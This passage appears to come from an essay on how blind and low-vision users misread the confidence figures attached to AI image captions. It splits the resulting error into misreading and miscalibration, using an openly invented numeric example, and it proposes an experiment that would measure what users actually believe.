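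**Listeners can misread an accurate statement of confidence.** The skateboard caption was wrong, and the woman who heard it believed it despite the hedge. A user could also take "marble (56%)" to mean a 56% chance that the table is marble, when it means that five of nine descriptions mentioned marble. Or a user could take low confidence as a sign that their photo was bad. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that when a tool fails without giving a specific reason, blind users tend to blame themselves. Retaking the photo may help if it was blurred, but if the model misread a clear label, another photo may produce the same mistake.

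For a single claim, the gap between what a listener believes and how often such claims are true has two parts:

belief − accuracy = (belief − stated confidence) + (stated confidence − accuracy)

The first part is misreading and the second is miscalibration, and they can cancel out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a captioner states 90% confidence for claims that are true 70% of the time, and experienced users have learned to subtract 15 points. They put the chance that a claim is true at 75%, which is only 5 points too high. If the developer corrects the stated figure to 70% and users still subtract 15 points, their estimate falls to 55%, which is 15 points too low. Perfectly calibrating the captioner would then make its users' beliefs less accurate, at least until they adjust.

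These experiments recorded trust ratings, flagged claims, or decisions to accept or reject an answer, but none measured belief as a probability. A researcher could do so by reading people the caption "a white bottle that contains shampoo, 80% sure" and asking how likely it is that the bottle is white and, separately, that it contains shampoo. If people answer 80% to both, they are applying one figure to every claim. If they answer 95% to both, they are also reading the figure as higher than it is.
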